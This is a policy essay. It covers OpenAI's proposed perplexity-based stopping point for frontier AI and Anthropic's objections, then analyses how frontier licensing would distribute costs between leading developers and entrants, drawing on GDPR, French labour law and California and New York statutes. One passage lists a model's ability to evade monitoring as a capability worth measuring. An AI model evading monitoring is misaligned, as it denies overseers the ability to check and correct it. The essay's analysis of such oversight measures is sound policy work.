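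The 2026 statement is weaker on enforcement than the 2023 proposal. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that it names no outside verifier or government overseer, so it lacks the organisation that was meant to enforce the 2023 agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Altman did link the idea to commitments companies had made under what he called the White House Accords. By his description, those commit companies to establishing standards and best practices, which is much less than permission to limit progress together.

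### Perplexity

The suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen. Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

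(1/256)^(−1/4) = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Developers would have to set any limit based on this loss in hundredths of a point, so small measurement errors would matter a great deal.

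Perplexity has two advantages over the 2023 versions. It reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms, which a limit on compute does not account for. Developers can also forecast perplexity. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, so a developer could often tell in advance whether a planned model would cross the limit.

Perplexity is a strange measure of capability "relative to people", however. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the GPT-3 generation predict the next token better than people do. A perplexity score therefore cannot show how far ahead of people a model is in the abilities that matter for control.

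According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", to hold until developers understood their models and had better tools for monitoring them. Companies would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. This is more verification than Altman and Brockman proposed a week later, although the companies would still be checking one another.

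### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, loss covers only pre-training and misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz found the same problem in OpenAI's own figures,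 which show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit could have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word containing Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, no matter how capable it is otherwise.

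The third objection is that developers who can't improve pre-training will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says Anthropic also worries that companies could use the time at the limit to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

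To estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would leave, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would work harder on everything else. Ivanov says that halving the speed would still be better than nothing, and might be the right amount.

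Comparing companies would also be difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one is not equivalent to 0.80 at the other. They may also divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000, the average loss per token is 1.0 if the passage is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.25 if it is divided into 800. A shared test set and a correction for token length would fix most of this. Ivanov made such a correction and found that his results were nearly the same for code and ordinary web text.

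Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. 凤凰网科技 reports that he would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that he also mentioned evaluators embedded in the companies, a form of outside checking missing from both OpenAI texts. His list is closer to the capability that OpenAI wanted to limit in May 2023, but it brings back the problem that developers can measure most of these things only after building the model.

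The two sides hold fairly similar positions, since Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements". In an interview published on 7 December, he repeated that "we must establish a stopping point". Neither he nor Kaplan has proposed a number for that point.

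## Whether incumbents or entrants would have borne more of the cost

Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Senator Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong if Congress created an AI agency. Altman mentioned the risk of falling behind China, then the risk of burdening the wrong companies. According to the transcript Hendrix published, he wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", and said regulation had clearly created such burdens before.

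Marcus agreed with all of this. He said an agency could be "more like greenwashing", with no real effect on safety, while imposing "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Neither of them explained how Congress could tell in advance whether a licence would have this effect.

Some senators thought the market was already too concentrated. Booker found it "really terrifying" that so few companies had so much influence over people's lives. Altman answered that having few leading developers would make them easier to watch, though there had to be enough to give consumers a choice. His answer is awkward for his own proposal, because a licensing office has the easiest job in the kind of market that worried Booker. Marcus feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy", and Blumenthal warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger".

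### Four kinds of company

The senators mostly spoke of big companies and small ones, but a licence for frontier models would have affected four kinds of company differently.

Frontier developers would have needed a licence for each new generation of models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* lists only five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

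In 2023, xAI, Inflection and the French company Mistral were among the well-funded developers trying to reach the frontier. Once there, they would have needed the same licence as the leaders but would have lacked the income the leaders already had.

Developers who stayed below the threshold would not have needed a licence. The many businesses that build products on other companies' models would not have needed one either, but they would have depended on a supplier that did.

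When Altman talked about protecting start-ups, he mostly described the developers below the threshold and the businesses using other companies' models. But the entrants that could take customers from OpenAI were the well-funded ones, and he offered them no exemption.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a leading developer spends $1 billion on a new model, and an entrant with a cleverer method builds one that is nearly as good for $100 million. Both models are above the licensing threshold, so each developer must pay for the tests, security checks and legal work that the licence requires. Each spends $10 million, since testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whoever built it. The authority then takes three months to decide.

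The $10 million is 1 per cent of the leader's budget and 10 per cent of the entrant's. The delay costs each company the extra money it would have earned from its new model during the wait. The leader expects to earn $4 billion a year from the new model, but it keeps earning $3 billion a year from the old one while it waits, so it loses a quarter of the $1 billion difference, or $250 million. The entrant expects $200 million a year and has nothing else to sell, so it loses a quarter of that, or $50 million.

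| Illustrative figures | Leader | Entrant | Developer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development budget | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| Fixed cost of the licence | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (10%) | 0 |
| Revenue lost in three months | $250 million (25%) | $50 million (50%) | 0 |
| Total | $260 million (26%) | $60 million (60%) | 0 |

The leader pays more than four times as much as the entrant in dollars, but less than half as much relative to its budget.

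This result would reverse if the leader's new model brought in more than about $2.4 billion a year on top of existing sales, which could happen if the model opened up a new market. The leader would then bear the heavier burden as a share of its budget too. For both companies, the delay matters much more than the fixed cost, so a licensing authority that wanted to help entrants would do better to decide quickly than to waive its fees.

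The table leaves out the risk that the entrant runs out of money. The entrant must keep paying its researchers and renting chips while it waits for a licence, and investors may hesitate to fund a company whose only product the authority might refuse. It might therefore not survive a $60 million loss, even though a leader can survive losing $260 million.

### A fixed line, a moving line and a head start

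Under a fixed threshold, every developer that crosses it needs a licence, no matter when. If the leader gets its licence this year and the entrant builds an equally capable model two years later, the entrant still pays its $60 million. By then the authority may know a lot about such models, and the leader will have been selling one for two years.

Under the moving threshold Altman described in June, this entrant could have matched the leader's approved model without a licence, while the leader would have needed a new licence for each new generation. This is close to what Altman told Welch he wanted.

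| Illustrative cost | Leader's next model | Entrant that matches an approved model | Entrant that overtakes the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | $260 million | $60 million | $60 million or more |
| Threshold that moves with what is known to be safe | $260 million | 0 | $60 million or more |

A moving threshold therefore favours imitators. The leader pays to produce the safety evidence, and its rivals benefit for free. Makers of generic drugs benefit similarly from the original manufacturer's trials, but that manufacturer usually gets some years of exclusive sales first. Altman suggested no such reward. A moving threshold also doesn't help an entrant that wants to overtake the leader, and gives it a new reason to settle for second place. Entrants do sometimes overtake. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and about two years later it took the lead in training compute with Grok-3.

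*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a fixed threshold would catch more new models each year than the year before. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year. Altman's version would probably have covered even fewer, because a model slightly behind the leader's would not have needed a licence.

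A company that trained its model before the rules began would have had another advantage. If Congress had set a fixed threshold just below GPT-4 and exempted models already on sale, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence while a competitor with an equally good model had to apply for one and wait. In the meantime, OpenAI would have gained customers and money for its next model. Such exemptions are common in new laws because legislators don't like to take away products that people already use. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply.

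Under Altman's June formulation, the competitor would also have been exempt if GPT-4 counted as safe. But if Congress had simply assumed that GPT-4 was safe, OpenAI would have been the only leading developer that never paid to set the level everyone else had to compare themselves with.

### The case that licences protect incumbents

A few days after the hearing, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in Understanding AI, that a licensing law could "cement the dominance" of companies like Google and OpenAI by making it harder for start-ups to create their own foundation models. He suggested waiting a year or two to see how the technology developed. In the meantime, he wrote, Congress could fund research into AI's potential harms and create an agency, modelled on the one that investigates plane crashes, to investigate weaknesses in cybersecurity.

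Lee did not estimate how large the effect would be. The proposal had hardly any details when he wrote, and he quoted the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as saying she was "a little perplexed" by it. His advice to wait would have helped entrants in one respect, since xAI reached the frontier in those years without asking permission, but it would also have left the leaders free to extend their lead.

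In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would train their models without a licence. Governments could monitor data centres, but they would have to monitor more of them as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. They concluded that a licence based on a compute threshold would "at most, buy a few years of time".

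Their example of cheap training is Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, which used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. Falcon was much weaker than GPT-4, so Altman would not have required a licence for it. The example shows that many developers might one day be able to cross a threshold that only a few companies could reach in 2023.

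Narayanan and Kapoor also think licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of apps use the same model, a security flaw in it affects them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it rates badly may be turned down everywhere. The few developers would have great influence over what people can say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it. They could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

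The essay's claims that governments can't enforce licences and that licences would shut out competitors can both be true, because a law can burden people who obey it even if others ignore it. A start-up with investors, offices and business customers would have to apply for a licence, while a criminal group or a foreign government would not bother. The essay's claim about time is harder to reconcile with its claim about monopoly. If a threshold loses its effect within a few years because so many developers can cross it, any monopoly that depends on it should weaken too.

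Falling training costs can also make a fixed threshold harder on entrants. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and its licence costs $10 million. If training costs fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, as they did for image recognition, a new developer could build the same model for about $2.3 million. The licence would then cost more than four times as much as the training. Congress could prevent this by raising the threshold or simplifying the application for familiar kinds of models, but the leading developers would have little reason to ask for either change.

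### The cost of training compared with the cost of a licence

The usual reply is that the cost of training a model is already a much bigger obstacle to entrants than a licence would be. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers spent on 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Each estimate is the value that the chips and other equipment lost during the final training run, based on their purchase price, plus the cost of electricity.

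By this method, GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, far less than the roughly $800 million spent on the equipment, because OpenAI could use the equipment again afterwards. Including experiments and failed attempts raises the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 to $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Staff accounted for between 29 and 49 per cent of total development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, counting company shares as pay. They conclude that developing a frontier model already cost more than $100 million in total.

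A $10 million licence looks fairly small against these sums, at about 1 per cent of the price of GPT-4's equipment and less than a tenth of the total cost of development. Developers without their own equipment were already at a disadvantage, because cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

Training costs have risen a lot since then. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had multiplied by 2.4 each year from 2016, a rate that would bring the largest run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Actual growth seems to have been somewhat slower. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's estimates, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's, or roughly $400 million, compared with about 18 times under the earlier trend. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also puts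 individual training programmes in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

Total spending by the leading companies has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A $10 million licence would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending.

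The market also lost at least one entrant even though no licensing law was in force. Inflection largely stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

So the reply is convincing for any developer that tries to match the leaders' spending, but much less so for one that catches up cheaply. Epoch reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, yet the best Chinese open models are only a few months behind the frontier. An American company with similar skills and income would feel the expense of a $10 million licence, and would feel a three-month delay even more. Such companies may be the best hope of serious competition at the frontier, because so few others can raise tens of billions of dollars.

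High training costs also don't justify an unnecessary licence. If only five companies can afford to compete, discouraging a sixth does more damage than it would in a market with hundreds of firms.

### Market concentration after Europe's privacy law

No government has enacted a frontier licence of the kind OpenAI proposed, so nobody has measured how one affects competition. The nearest evidence comes from other industries.

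The EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how it affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers' systems each site contacted.

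One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep large suppliers than small ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from suppliers that handled personal data, and Google and Facebook gained the most. In advertising, sites used 24 per cent fewer suppliers and concentration rose by 25 per cent.

By the end of 2018, websites' use of suppliers and overall market concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still about 6 per cent more concentrated than before the law. Johnson and colleagues trust their short-term results more than these later ones, because websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade and there was no suitable group of unaffected sites for comparison. They also measured only which suppliers the websites used,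 so they can't say whether the large suppliers raised their prices.

The privacy law covered small firms as well as large ones, while OpenAI wanted to exempt developers below a threshold, so in that respect the study probably overstates the effect of a frontier licence. But the websites themselves chose which suppliers to drop, and they may have kept the large ones because those offered better products or seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. Similarly, a hospital or bank might insist on a licensed AI model even when the law did not require it, because a licence would look like a government guarantee of safety. A small developer could then lose that customer despite being exempt.

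The recovery may not happen under licensing either. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had time to learn they could add suppliers again without being punished. A developer could not ignore a licence as easily if the authority had to approve its model before release. The advertising results may be the better guide, since the effect lasted longest where regulators scrutinised most closely.

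### French firms with 49 workers

In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed information on their staff to the government. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these rules using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

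The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France there are too many firms with just under 50 workers and too few with just over 50, which suggests that some firms stay small to avoid the rules. Garicano and colleagues describe the choice with an equation. Let α be the ability of the firm's manager, f(n) the output of n workers under a manager of standard ability, and w the wage. Above the threshold N, which is 49 workers, the firm pays a fixed cost F, and each worker costs τ times the wage. A firm gains nothing by growing from N to a larger size n if

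αf(N) − wN = αf(n) − τwn − F

A firm with a less able manager stays at 49 workers, and one with a better manager grows and accepts the cost.

A fixed cost keeps firms that would have been slightly over the threshold below it, but in the model the largest firms grow a little because wages fall. A cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller. Garicano and colleagues found that the cost per worker mattered more in France and was equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost somewhat less. Small firms gained because they paid lower wages without having to follow the rules. The estimated total loss was 3.4 per cent of France's GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

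An AI licence would impose both kinds of cost. Tests and paperwork are a fixed cost, which would mainly deter developers that could only just afford to cross the threshold. The cost of a delay is more like the French cost per worker, because it grows with a company's expected sales, so it would affect the leaders too. The French results therefore suggest that a cheap but slow licence would burden every developer above the threshold, while a quick but expensive one would mostly protect the leaders from new competitors.

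We can learn very little about AI from the size of the French effect. A firm with 49 workers can make the same product as a firm with 55, but a developer that stays below a compute threshold usually gets a worse model. The gains for small French firms probably wouldn't carry over either, since they came from lower wages, and a licence would be unlikely to reduce OpenAI's or Google's demand for chips enough to lower prices for everyone else. There are also too few frontier developers to detect a gap just above the threshold, whereas Garicano and colleagues had data on thousands of French firms.

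### Businesses that build on other companies' models

A company that uses OpenAI's models in its own product would have paid very little for OpenAI's licence. In the worked example, the leader's $10 million cost is a quarter of 1 per cent of the $4 billion it expects to earn in a year. If the leader passed the whole cost on to customers, a business that spent $100,000 a year on the model would pay $250 more. The business would also wait three months for the new model, but so would its competitors, unless they could get a similar one abroad.

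Rules about how people use AI, which Montgomery preferred, would cost these businesses more, because they would have to assess the effects of high-risk uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on such rules risks "spreading an undue compliance burden to firms throughout the economy". Only a few companies develop frontier models, but a great many banks, clinics and employers use them. On this point, OpenAI's proposal was better for small companies than the main alternative.

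Losing a supplier would have been a bigger risk for these businesses. Lee reported that critics of the EU's draft AI Act expected some American developers to be unable or unwilling to comply, which could have cut European companies off from the best models. A licensing authority that refused or withdrew a model's licence would likewise have cut off every business using that model. If licensing had left fewer developers at the frontier, the remaining ones could also have charged their customers more, which could easily have cost a small business more than its share of the licence.

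Some businesses retrain the models they buy, and a licensing law would have to specify when that makes them developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers covering companies that fine-tune a model with more than 15 per cent of the compute used to train it. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million to train, so a company would have to spend over $15 million on fine-tuning it to be covered, which very few small businesses would do by accident.

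### What later laws cost, and which developers they cover

The later laws on frontier AI can show what the fixed costs of a licence might have been, although none of them requires a developer to wait for permission.

Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act differ widely when applied to frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites two: as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and as much as 17 per cent of development costs. For a model that costs €1 billion to develop, the first is 0.04 per cent of development costs, while the second is 17 per cent, or €170 million. The two estimates are equal only when development costs about €2.4 million, far less than for a frontier model.

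*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the 17 per cent figure, citing a 2021 study. The Act was then a draft with no separate duties for general-purpose models, so the figure can't be an estimate of what those duties cost OpenAI or Mistral. It therefore doesn't show that frontier rules ruin entrants or that they cost the leaders hundreds of millions.

Counts of the developers covered are more reliable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reported that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and two were above the American threshold of 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found that fewer than ten developers in the world seemed to have a model above 1.5 × 10²⁵. The European threshold therefore covered some companies well behind the leaders, while the American one covered almost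 nobody except the leaders.

California's SB 53 uses the higher threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier draft of the law, says that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above it. It puts the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, which early-stage start-ups could not afford. But developers must also count the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, so a company that keeps improving one model could cross the threshold gradually. The state's yearly review must consider whether developers can tell if the law covers them, according to Goodwin. This should help small companies that can't afford a lawyer to find out.

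The leading developers already did much of what California's frontier model disclosure law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers can meet the disclosure duties with the system cards they already publish, like OpenAI's for GPT-4. A new developer has to write its first system card, but it can learn from the ones the leading developers have published. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the law's approach as "very light-touch".

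An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been more expensive for everyone it covered. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required safety measures before training and annual independent audits. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, so larger developers would have faced larger fines. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes, but the threat of such a fine might deter a struggling entrant.

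CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. Incumbents have an advantage under such laws because the practices were mostly theirs to begin with. The advantage is probably small as long as the duties are mainly to publish documents.

The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York also spare smaller entrants some duties, an exemption Altman never proposed. In California, a developer with less revenue must still publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains, but it does not have to publish a full safety framework. In New York it does not have to register with the state either, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies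 Report Disasters* (2026). New York has not named the companies it expects to register. The entrant in the worked example, with $200 million in expected revenue, would avoid the heavier duties in both states, but under OpenAI's 2023 proposals it would have needed the same licence as Google.
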